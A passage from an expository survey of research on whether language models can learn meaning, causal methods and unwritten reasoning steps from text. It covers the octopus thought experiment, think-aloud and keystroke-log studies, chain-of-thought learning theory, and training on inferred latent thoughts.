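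Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results corrects both mistakes. More records of the same kind would not, and neither would a larger model. In the card game, a model that imitates winners starts with a diamond a third of the time, but that share rises to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths as it keeps learning from its own wins. The retraining data must include the results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is simply added to a web corpus, training on it will confirm the model's delusions. They note that the problem is small when the rest of the text makes clear what the writer knew.

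### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Words refer to things outside the text, and the text may not determine which things. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the visible or audible side of language, and meaning as the relation between forms and what people use them to communicate.

They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only answer "Cool idea, great job!", because B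 often wrote that. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, which the octopus can't give.

The argument is about identifiability. If people on another pair of islands called vines "ropes" and thorns "nails" but happened to send the same messages as the first pair, the octopus would learn the same patterns in both places, even though the words referred to different objects.

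When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the plea about the bear, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current AI assistants give sensible advice about both bears and catapults, so the story is a poor guide to what such systems can write. They had more to learn from than the octopus, which overheard only two people, because a web corpus includes many descriptions of ropes, coconuts and bears. But their success doesn't cleanly test the argument, since post-training and often images have also shaped them. Good written advice also doesn't show that a system could pick out a coconut from a row of fruit.

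Part of the disagreement is about what "meaning" covers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the standing meaning of an expression from what a speaker intends to communicate by using it. A learner might work out from many kettle reviews what "do not buy" generally means, but be unable to tell whether a particular reviewer wanted to warn strangers or harm a competitor. In the chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues found no conclusive reason to think either that foundation models could never understand language or that they certainly could.

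### What tests in program code can teach

Bender and Koller make the same argument about programming languages. A model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, would be given examples of what programs look like but not of what they do. Critics replied that shared code includes tests, such as a line stating that x equals 3 after an earlier line has set it to 3. Programmers expect their tests to pass, so the text contains information about what the code does. Bender and Koller accept this, but only for a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret tests.

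In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could gain if it could ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. The learner had only to tell which expressions are equivalent, not what they refer to in the world.

If the value of an expression never depends on context, as with "2 + 6", the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and represents the expression by that string's position. "2 + 6" and "8" get the same position, so the learner treats them as equivalent.

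If values can depend on context, the learner may fail. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of programming languages, each with a secret number M and a function that reports whether a number n is smaller than M. In one of these languages M is infinite, so the answer is always "true". If the learner tries every n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "true", the results fit both an infinite M and an M of 1,001. However many values the learner tries, a finite M just above the largest fits equally well, so no algorithm can work for every language in the family.

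Unlike the coin-flipping machines, any two of these languages differ on some question, so unlimited data would distinguish them, but no finite number of questions is sure to be enough. The obstacle is smaller in practice. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also use a strict standard that allows no errors in any context. They expect a similar result to hold for natural languages but prove nothing about them.

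### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues fitted a formula to their orbit transformer's force predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. None of the formulas resembled Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them. Three of the formulas left out distance.

In this experiment, a planet's orbit does not reveal its mass or the force on it. A planet twice as heavy is pulled with twice the force but is also twice as hard to accelerate, so it follows the same orbit, provided it is much lighter than its sun. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the transformer two true force values from each test orbit. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the transformer only had to infer how the force depends on distance.

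A planet's changing speed and direction show how strongly it accelerates at each point, so the data contain the effect of distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple algorithm the true masses, positions and velocities, its predictions yielded Newton's law in all five samples. The transformer's failure therefore reflects how it learned more than any limit on what can be inferred from orbits. One of Liu and colleagues' networks represented the forces almost exactly, which supports this reading.

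A model trained on text about a law will not necessarily use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of planets in five solar systems. They also gave the true force at ten of the 450 time steps in each, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models' training text surely included Newton's law many times, but most of their predictions for the other time steps were poor. The test was small, and newer models may do better.

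Physicists can check a network against a known law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they found forces inside their network because they knew to look for them. Nobody has a comparable equation for how a reviewer judges a kettle.

### How varied text narrows the possibilities

A web corpus is far more varied than a printout of coin flips, and this variety rules out many rival explanations. A rise in angry kettle reviews may not show whether more kettles leak or buyers complain more readily. But if posts about leaks also become more common on repair forums, while toaster reviews are no angrier than before, an increase in leaks is the more likely explanation. Such comparisons work whenever rival explanations predict different text somewhere in the corpus. They cannot distinguish a bad chess player who wants to win from a confused one who wants to lose, because the two would behave alike in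 every context. They also don't help with situations that nobody has written about.

Texts also describe experiments. Someone on a repair forum may report that the kettle stopped leaking after they replaced the seal, which is much better evidence of a cause than a thousand complaints that mention both old seals and leaks. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that systems that learn only from data can find associations but cannot reason about actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper are experimental even for someone who only reads it. A learner can therefore find out about causes that people have tested and reported, but it has no such evidence for untested ones. The reports may also be a biased sample, since people are more likely to describe a repair that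 worked than one that made no difference.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a learner can learn a method for finding causes rather than a list of known causes. They simulated systems of five variables, A to E, in which some variables influenced others. An expert changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to imitate records of the expert's actions. In all the records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly.

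The network then acted in new systems where E depended mainly on D. It experimented as the expert had, found the link and achieved close to the best possible result. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. To succeed, the network had to make changes in a new system itself rather than just watch it.

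Written explanations helped when the records were ambiguous. In another set of tasks, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not reveal which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned from explanations about texture chose by texture. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, did a similar task in words. After four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered, it could discover by experiment that the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

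These results are compatible with the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. The expert in the five-variable systems discovered everything through experiments that appear in the records, so an imitator could repeat them and learn as much, but the expert with the two boxes knew something the records left out. Imitation works much better when writers record how they found things out than when they record only what they did. Lampinen and colleagues also used small systems without feedback loops, whereas in a quarrel each person's anger feeds the other's.

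A model that can act later can therefore make up for some of what its corpus leaves out. It could offer the losing chess player a prize for winning and see whether they play better. It couldn't do this with a dead player known only from match records. Even with a living player, the result would need interpreting. A player who didn't improve might not want the prize, or might already be playing as well as possible.

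## Does writing record how people actually reasoned?

People often write down a conclusion and some reasons for it after they have finished thinking, rather than recording how they reached it. The reasons may be good even if they aren't what led the writer to the conclusion.

### The scientific paper

In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that the scientific paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of inventing results. In the standard format, scientists describe their methods, list their results without comment, and only then appear to wonder what the results mean. Medawar said they actually start with an expectation, which determines which experiments they do and which observations they treat as relevant.

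An engineer who studies leaking kettles, for example, might suspect the seal from the start because a kettle at home once failed that way. The paper would describe tests of the seal, the lid and the body, and conclude that the seal caused the leak. Everything in it could be true, but a reader would not learn why the engineer first suspected the seal.

Medawar drew on an older distinction between finding a result and justifying it, which philosophers call the context of discovery and the context of justification. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell had argued that no rules can guide discovery. On this view, a hypothesis begins as a guess, but scientists can test it rigorously by working out its implications and checking them. Papers are therefore good evidence of how scientists defend a claim but much weaker evidence of how they came to think of it. Medawar admitted that he exaggerated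 somewhat, and he offered no data, leaving later speakers to supply the facts.

Medawar treated deduction as an exception, since a mathematician who derives a theorem can discover and prove it in the same act. But mathematicians also describe seeing an answer before they can prove it. Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, apparently without any preceding thought. A published proof lets readers check such an idea but need not mention how it arose.

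### Confident explanations that are wrong

The engineer could presumably have told us about the kettle at home, but in other cases people do not know what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described small experiments in which they controlled an influence on people's responses and then asked the people to explain their responses.

In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

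In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named examples of categories such as detergents. Eight of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, such as the brand name Tide, and they doubled the average frequency of those answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About half of the students who gave a prompted answer would have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been right, but they don't account for the doubling.

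A third experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their responses by applying common beliefs about cause and effect, instead of remembering what happened in their minds.

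If so, a language model could learn these beliefs from text and predict people's explanations very well without learning anything about what had influenced those people. When a reviewer writes that they bought a kettle because of its thermostat, the sentence may show what people consider a sensible reason to buy a kettle rather than why this reviewer bought one.

The experiments do not show that people are usually wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective, and argued that the results of their own experiments could reflect participants' ideas of what the experimenters expected.

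### When thinking aloud is reliable

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that how accurately people report their thinking depends on what they are asked and when. They proposed that people can report what they are currently attending to, which stays in short-term memory for a few seconds. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report an intermediate result such as 315 (7 × 45), because they have to keep it in mind. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers the answer and has no intermediate step to report.

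This account distinguishes three kinds of report:

- People who say aloud thoughts that are already in words should think as they otherwise would, at the same speed.
- People who have to put images or other non-verbal thoughts into words should think in the same way but more slowly.
- People who have to give reasons, or describe things they would not normally notice, must do extra thinking, which may change how they solve the problem.

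Later research mostly supports these predictions. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), whereas describing or explaining thoughts improved it. Both took extra time.

Concurrent reports also tend to match what people do. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people said where they would put each card before placing it, and they put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials. But that task was simple, and a report can match behaviour and still be incomplete. People leave out steps that have become automatic and often stop talking when a problem gets difficult, so what they say is better evidence of their reasoning than what they omit.

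Ericsson and Simon argued that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for information that participants never had. A student who named Tide could not remember being more likely to do so than students in another group, because the student had never made that comparison. Some participants also answered after a delay, or had to say how they would have reacted to something they had not seen, and in such cases people can only theorise.

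The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are paying attention to and can often report intermediate results. Thinking aloud can reveal that a shopper is looking at the stockings on the right, but not necessarily what drew the shopper to them.

Researchers long avoided large think-aloud studies because transcripts took so much work to analyse. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 1, 2, 4 and 8, a player can make (8 − 2) × 4 × 1. That answer does not show whether the player tried combinations until one worked or noticed that 6 × 4 is 24 and looked for a way to make 6.

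Researchers can distinguish these methods using the transcripts, which a language model converted into diagrams of the steps each player considered. The model agreed with human coders somewhat less than the coders agreed with each other. Players mentioned an intermediate goal, such as making a six, in only 9% of the trials analysed.

In a study by Wurgaft and colleagues, players who thought aloud solved 49% of problems, compared with 53% for a silent group on the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance. The players who thought aloud took about seven seconds longer on average, but the same problems were hard for both groups. The researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant, even though the software reminded players to speak when they stopped talking.

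Such transcripts may also help researchers choose between mechanisms that predict similar behaviour. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used data from 72 people who each thought aloud while making 19 risky choices. A language model wrote short programs to explain each person's choices, first from the choices alone and then from both the choices and the transcripts.

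With the transcripts, the best program fitted held-out choices better for 43 of the 72 people and belonged to a different family of mechanisms for 50. Often, a program that first combined each option's gains, losses and probabilities replaced one that directly compared the values of two options. The transcripts clearly affected which explanation was selected, but this does not show that the new explanation was correct. Some of the switching may also be due to chance, since a language model can propose different programs each time it is prompted.

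### What writers delete

Thinking aloud also changed how researchers understand writing. Hayes and Flower (1980), in *Writing as Problem Solving*, used think-aloud transcripts to build a model of how people write. Their fuller theory, published in 1981, has three main processes: planning, "translating" ideas into words, and reviewing. Thomson (2026) explains in *the process of writing* that writers move between these processes rather than finishing one before starting the next. A writer may plan in the middle of a sentence, or reject a word before writing it.

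Keystroke logs capture part of this activity by recording the time and place of every insertion and deletion, so a researcher can replay how a text developed. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) logged the keystrokes of ten graduate students for four months as they worked on five computer science papers. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. One writer changed "We believe" to "We posit", and a reader of the final version would see only the more formal verb.

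Annotators classified 65% of the logged actions as writing or inserting material, 25% as revision and 10% as planning. The planning figure is surely too low, because plans people make in their heads produce no keystrokes. The annotators also inferred each writer's intention from the edits, so the labels are not the writers' own reports.

*The KLiCKe corpus* (Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, 2025) describes a larger collection, which contains logs of about 5,000 argumentative essays by American adults. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) uses this collection to study how connections between distant words develop. In the finished essays, words a few dozen positions apart are more similar in meaning than they would be if the words were shuffled.

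Among 612 essays of similar final length, the pattern did not yet hold for words 32 to 63 positions apart after 20% of the writing time, but it did by 60%. When an essay departed from the typical pattern for its length, revisions tended to bring it back. The finished essays alone could show the pattern but not how it arose, much as Zipf's law does not reveal how people choose words.

A keystroke log can distinguish someone composing an essay from someone copying it, even if they submit the same words. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) cites research showing that copying mostly involves perception and movement, whereas composing also requires generating language. People who are composing pause to plan, type in bursts about a clause long, and go back to delete and retype.

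A particular pause is harder to interpret. *IRIS* (2026), a tool for exploring a document's history, uses rules of thumb. It treats a long pause before a burst of typing as planning and a segment with more than three deletions as reviewing. Mikhaylovskiy points out that a pause may accompany several different processes, and that a writer may review a paragraph without changing it.

One way to check is to ask the writer. Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) did this in *AToM CoWriter*, where 16 engineers wrote short stories in an editor that recorded their typing. When the engineers felt stuck, they chose one of six processes, such as generating ideas or evaluating, and described the difficulty aloud. With this method, writers label their own processes, but only at moments of difficulty, and the labeling interrupts their writing.

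Typing habits do not reliably characterise a person either. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* found that most measures taken from students' logs varied considerably from one task to another. Only a few, such as the timing of keystrokes within words, were moderately stable.

### Which texts preserve the most

How much of people's reasoning a text records depends largely on when they write it and whether they can edit it before anyone else reads it.

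| Kind of text | What it usually preserves | What it usually loses |
|---|---|---|
| Finished paper | Evidence and arguments for a result | Hunches, failed attempts and the order of events |
| Mathematical proof | Steps that let others check the result | Why anyone tried those steps |
| Forum thread | Questions, mistakes and corrections in order | What people thought or tried between posts |
| Chat log | Each message as sent, in order | Discarded wording and the shared situation |
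| Version history | Successive drafts | Anything added and removed between saved versions |
| Keystroke log | Every insertion, deletion and pause | The thoughts behind them |
| Think-aloud transcript | Thoughts in attention, including dead ends | Automatic steps and anything left unsaid |

A forum thread may come close to thinking aloud if someone posts "replaced the seal, still leaking, trying the lid next" while repairing a kettle. If the same person instead writes a guide after fixing the kettle, they may leave out the failed repair. Forum users also write for an audience, so even a post written during the repair may omit an embarrassing guess.

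Many version histories begin too late to show the whole writing process. Le and colleagues note that earlier datasets often compared versions of finished manuscripts from preprint archives, which don't show how the first version came about.

Think-aloud transcripts preserve failed attempts unusually well. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 of these transcripts, with a median length of 326 words, from 236 people working on 30 problems. Of the attempts that could be marked right or wrong, 62% were wrong, and a book of model solutions to the same problems would contain none of these mistakes.

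However, the most detailed records are the rarest. These collections contain thousands of texts, whereas a web corpus contains trillions of words, most of which people could revise before publishing. This shortage is one reason some researchers train models on reconstructed thoughts instead.

### When writing is part of the thinking

Writing can be part of reasoning as well as a more or less faithful record of earlier thinking. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 on paper writes 315 and 450 and then adds them, and many people could not finish the calculation without writing these numbers down.

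Longer texts can work in the same way. Hayes and Flower found that writers may change their goals as a result of writing. A reviewer might start a complaint about a kettle, notice while describing the leak that it began after the kettle fell, and end up advising readers to handle it carefully. In Andreas's three-step model, a writer forms an intention and then puts it into words, but here the words also change the intention. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* (2012), Hayes counted the importance of the text produced so far among the parts of the early model that researchers still accept.

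Experiments on spoken explanations suggest that putting reasons into words can change how people think. In a study of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs, some people had to give a reason for every move while practising. Ericsson and Simon report that this group later solved a harder version in fewer moves. Writing down reasons may have a similar effect, though this experiment did not test that. If it does, a written explanation may be a good record of how the writer reasoned while composing it, even if it describes an earlier decision poorly.

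Even then, the finished text preserves only part of that reasoning. The careless reviewer may delete the opening complaint that led to the discovery about the fall. Writers also switch between tasks as they work. Le and colleagues found that more than half of the students' working sessions combined at least three kinds of activity, such as drafting, clarifying and reorganising. A paper's introduction may therefore contain sentences that its author wrote after the conclusion. A language model trained on the finished paper from left to right still learns to predict the conclusion from those sentences.

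## Can a model learn reasoning steps that writers left out?

A forum post may correctly attribute a kettle's leak to its seal without explaining how the author worked this out. A model trained on the post has to learn the missing steps from elsewhere in the corpus, infer them, or produce the answer without them. Even if it learns or infers steps that lead to the right answer, the author may have used different ones.

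### Learning from answers and learning from steps

Joshi and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for this problem in 2025. In it, an expert follows a fixed rule that takes a string of tokens and produces the next one. Starting with a question, the expert applies the rule T times, each time adding the new token to the string. The T new tokens form a chain of thought, and the last one is the answer.

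A learner is given the family of rules that the expert's rule belongs to, but not the rule itself. Each training example contains a question and either the last token, if the learner trains on answers alone, or all T tokens, if it trains on a chain of thought. The test in both cases is to give the final answer to a new question.

The parity problem shows how much the steps can matter. It can be pictured as a panel of 50 switches, some of which are connected to a lamp. Flipping a connected switch turns the lamp on or off, and flipping any other switch does nothing. Each question is a string of 50 bits, with a 1 for each switch that someone flips and a 0 for the rest. If the lamp starts off, it ends up on only if an odd number of connected switches are flipped. The learner has to find out which switches are connected.

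There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of connected switches, or about 10¹⁵. A learner that saw only the lamp's final state and tested a million sets per second could need 36 years to try them all.

A chain of thought records the lamp's state after each switch. Each step then depends on only two bits, the lamp's previous state and whether someone flipped the next switch. If someone flips switch 7 and the lamp changes, switch 7 is connected. If people flip each switch half the time, one example shows whether each of about 25 switches is connected, and after ten examples an average of only 0.05 switches remain undetermined.

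The steps reduce both the number of examples and the amount of computation the learner needs, but they reduce computation much more. Sixty answers contain enough information to solve the problem. Each one rules out about half of the remaining incorrect sets, so after 60 the chance that any still fits is less than one in a thousand (2⁵⁰/2⁶⁰).

A program designed for this problem can treat those answers as a system of equations and solve it almost instantly. But the problem is hard for a neural network because partial progress doesn't help, as with reversing a hash function. A set that is wrong about a single switch predicts the lamp correctly only half the time, no better than guessing.

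### How many examples a learner needs

For rules that produce one of two tokens, the number of examples needed to learn a single step is roughly proportional to

(v + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Here ε is the error rate the learner must achieve, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible the family of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible combination of outputs.

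Joshi and colleagues showed that for chains of T steps, the number of examples a learner needs grows at most in proportion to T when it sees only the answers, and at most in proportion to the logarithm of T when it sees every step. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with every step visible, the number need not grow with T. With answers alone, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules. If a text leaves out a thousand steps, the learner may therefore need about the same number of examples or roughly a thousand times as many.

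These results cover how many examples a learner needs, but not how long it takes to learn from them. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reports that an earlier method needed as few examples as possible but was far too slow to use. For every new question, it had to consider all the chains of thought that any rule in the family could produce.

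Their own method trains several predictors on random resamples of the examples and chooses each token by majority vote. For chains of 1,000 tokens and 99% confidence, 18 predictors are enough. When there are only two possible tokens, the method needs within a constant factor of the fewest possible examples. It is fast only if there is a fast way to find a rule that reproduces all the chains in a sample.

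All these proofs assume that the chains are complete and correct and that they all follow the same rule. People who write on forums skip steps, make mistakes and reason in different ways.

### When worked solutions are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studied training on a corpus with a few worked solutions among many bare answers. In the paper's version of the parity problem, the answer depends on every bit, but the network still has to learn this. A share p of the training texts gave the running total after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer.

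Researchers trained a transformer to predict the next token in texts, a quarter of which were worked solutions to 50-bit problems. After about ten million examples, it still did no better than guessing when they always took its most probable next token. When they instead drew tokens at random according to the network's probabilities, about a quarter of its outputs were worked solutions, and these were correct, so the network had learned the method. The rest were bare answers, which were correct half the time, making overall accuracy 62.5%.

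A model that always outputs the most probable token will not show the method, even if it has learned it, when the share p of worked solutions in the training texts is below one third. A worked solution begins with the first running total, which is the same as the first bit. Half of the bare answers also equal that bit. Among all training texts, a share p therefore start with the first bit and continue, while a share (1 − p)/2 start with it and stop. Continuing is more probable than stopping only if p is greater than (1 − p)/2, which means p is greater than 1/3. The transformers' accuracy changed at about this value of p.

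Reinforcement learning solved the problem. In its simplest form, the network generates solutions, a program checks them, and the network trains further on the correct ones. All of the worked solutions pass the check, but only half of the bare answers do, so the share of worked solutions rises from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

One round raises the share from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold. A share that starts at 1% takes six rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance level to 100% after training on a tiny fraction of the number of examples used earlier.

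The reinforcement learning made the network use the running total, a method it had already learned from text. It failed when the network had not learned such a method. For example, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to multiply seven-digit numbers from texts of which only 10% included working. The networks never learned from the working, so reinforcement learning had no method to reinforce.

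In another experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on school maths problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly made it as accurate as a model trained on worked solutions to every problem. It then improved further and produced solutions unlike those in the new training data, probably by drawing on its original pretraining. A base model can therefore have learned much more about reasoning from its corpus than its most probable answers show.

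The web probably contains a similar mixture, since a textbook may work through a problem that hundreds of forum posts answer in one line. But the worked solutions in the main experiments were all correct and complete, whereas people often make mistakes and skip steps when they write out their working. Reinforcement learning of this kind also requires a way to check answers, and a program can check a sum but not whether a reviewer judged a kettle fairly.

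The method also cannot increase the share of something that never appears. If no dog walker has ever written down how they decide what to do about a dog that bites, p is zero and stays zero. The model might still find a good approach by combining other things it learned, but rewarding good results would not show whether dog walkers use it.

### Writing the missing thoughts

Another approach is to have a model write the thoughts that are missing from a text. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as "the compressed final outcome of a verbose human thought process". If X is a piece of text and Z the thought behind it, then

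p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z).

The thought is a latent variable, like the intention in Andreas's account of how people produce text. Ruan and colleagues represent it in ordinary language, so a single language model can learn both to infer thoughts from text and to use them to predict text. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program cuts each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model than the one in training, receives a chunk and the text just before it. It writes out background knowledge and reasoning that could lead from the earlier text to the chunk.
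3. The smaller model trains on the documents with these thoughts inserted. A random choice puts each thought either before its chunk, which teaches the model to use thoughts to predict text, or after it, which teaches the model to infer thoughts from text.
4. In the self-taught version, the smaller model then takes over the writing. It proposes four thoughts for each chunk and keeps one, and the researchers train the next version of the model on the results. They repeat this step several times.

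To choose among the four thoughts, the procedure gives each one a weight of

w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).

This favours thoughts that are plausible in context, p(Z), and that make the chunk more probable, p(X | Z). Dividing by q(Z | X), the probability that the model would propose the thought, prevents a thought from being chosen merely because the model proposes it often. Suppose the only two candidates are equally plausible and equally likely to be proposed, but the chunk is three times as probable given the first. The procedure then keeps the first 75% of the time. With more candidates, the choice comes closer to what the model's probabilities imply about the thought behind the text, but those probabilities may not describe people accurately.

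### How much came from the teacher

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved after further training on different versions of the text. MATH consists of competition problems, and GSM8K of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
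| Original text, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| A much larger supply of original text, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The rise from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH exaggerates the benefit of inferring thoughts, because GPT-4o-mini, which generated them, had a lot of mathematical knowledge that TinyLlama lacked. Training on paraphrases with reasoning from the same teacher produced about 70% of the total gain, bringing the score to 19.4%. Only the remaining six points are evidence for keeping the original text and pairing each passage with its own thought. When the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, the model scored 22.4%, so about half of those six points depended on the pairing.

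The self-taught version relied less on the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote thoughts only for a starting set of 240 million tokens. TinyLlama then wrote its own for a separate corpus of 1.92 billion tokens. TinyLlama's MATH score improved for three rounds before levelling off. When the researchers also trained each version on MATH problems before testing it, the improvement continued into the fourth round. The self-taught models beat models trained on the original text alone, even with the same number of training tokens. Choosing from more candidate thoughts also produced better models.

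The teacher was used only for the starting set, so new information from it could not explain improvements from one round to the next. The thoughts did not add new observations of the world either. They could still help because a model with limited computation does not extract everything a text implies, and writing out an implication makes it easier to learn.

However, scores on GSM8K fell over successive rounds, while staying above those of models trained on the original text. Ruan and colleagues suggest that training on so much mathematical text may have made the model worse at understanding word problems. The drop disappeared when they trained the models on GSM8K problems before the test.

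### Beyond mathematics

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, applied the idea to legal opinions as well as mathematical and scientific text. They used the post-trained version of Gemma 2 to generate thoughts for training its own base model, so the teacher and the model in training were the same size.

Training on legal opinions with these thoughts raised the base model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 65.8% to 68.1%. Training on the opinions alone raised it to 66.7%. On the questions another model had rated hardest, accuracy was 52.5% with the thoughts and 44.6% without them. Thoughts about legal cases also improved scores in science and mathematics, so the model seems to have learned general habits of reasoning as well as law. But those habits may have come from the teacher's post-training rather than from the legal texts.

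A stricter test is whether training on inferred thoughts helps a model predict text that people wrote. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 200 million tokens of ordinary web text. A larger model wrote up to 32 thoughts per document, which the researchers inserted into the text. They measured how well the small models predicted other web pages that had no inserted thoughts.

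The inferred thoughts improved prediction as much as having 1.80 times as much real text would have. The equivalent figure was 1.48 for simple paraphrases and 1.64 for paraphrases of the same document placed one after another. Putting related texts together, without any inferred thoughts, therefore produced around half of the thoughts' advantage over simple paraphrases.

Kim and colleagues also used a stronger teacher, but a student five times as large benefited more. If the teacher's knowledge were the whole explanation, the more capable student should have benefited less. Ruan and colleagues had seen no such improvement in predicting mathematical web text, so the effect may depend on the corpus or on how many thoughts the teacher writes.

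### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Researchers can also train a model without a separate teacher by rewarding it for thoughts that help it predict the next token. This lets them use reinforcement learning on almost any text, because the text contains the correct continuation.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a model the beginning of a mathematical text and had it write out reasoning before guessing what came next. The model received a reward of 1 if its guess matched the text and 0 otherwise. They skipped tokens that were easy to predict.

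The original model predicted the hardest tokens correctly 20.4% of the time without written reasoning and 1.4% of the time with it. After training, the version that reasoned was correct 23.8% of the time. The original model had already been trained to reason through problems, so the experiment does not show that a base model could learn to reason from text alone.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from base models and used a more graduated reward. If c is the thought, x the next token and h the text so far, the reward is

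r = log p(x | h, c) − log p̄(x | h),

where p̄ is the probability assigned by a slightly older, averaged version of the model that has not seen the thought. A thought that raises the probability of the correct token from 20% to 60% earns log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. On average, the reward equals the reduction in prediction error. It therefore measures what a thought is worth in bits, much as one could measure the value of knowing a reviewer's attitude.

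The method raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the model trained with the method scored 42.5% and the ordinarily trained model scored 39.9%. The method also worked with text from Common Crawl, so it did not depend on specially written reasoning.

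RLP's advantage does not come only from using more computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave ordinary training 35 times as much text so that both methods used the same amount of computation, and RLP still scored 43.4% against 38.0%. They also compared RLP with RPT, the other reward method, on the same small base model. With equal computation, RLP scored 42.9% and RPT 35.7%, but when both trained on the same amount of text, the scores were closer, at 43.4% and 41.7%. RPT's developers had used a larger model that could already reason, and this comparison does not show which method would work better on such a model.

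### Why a useful thought need not be the writer's

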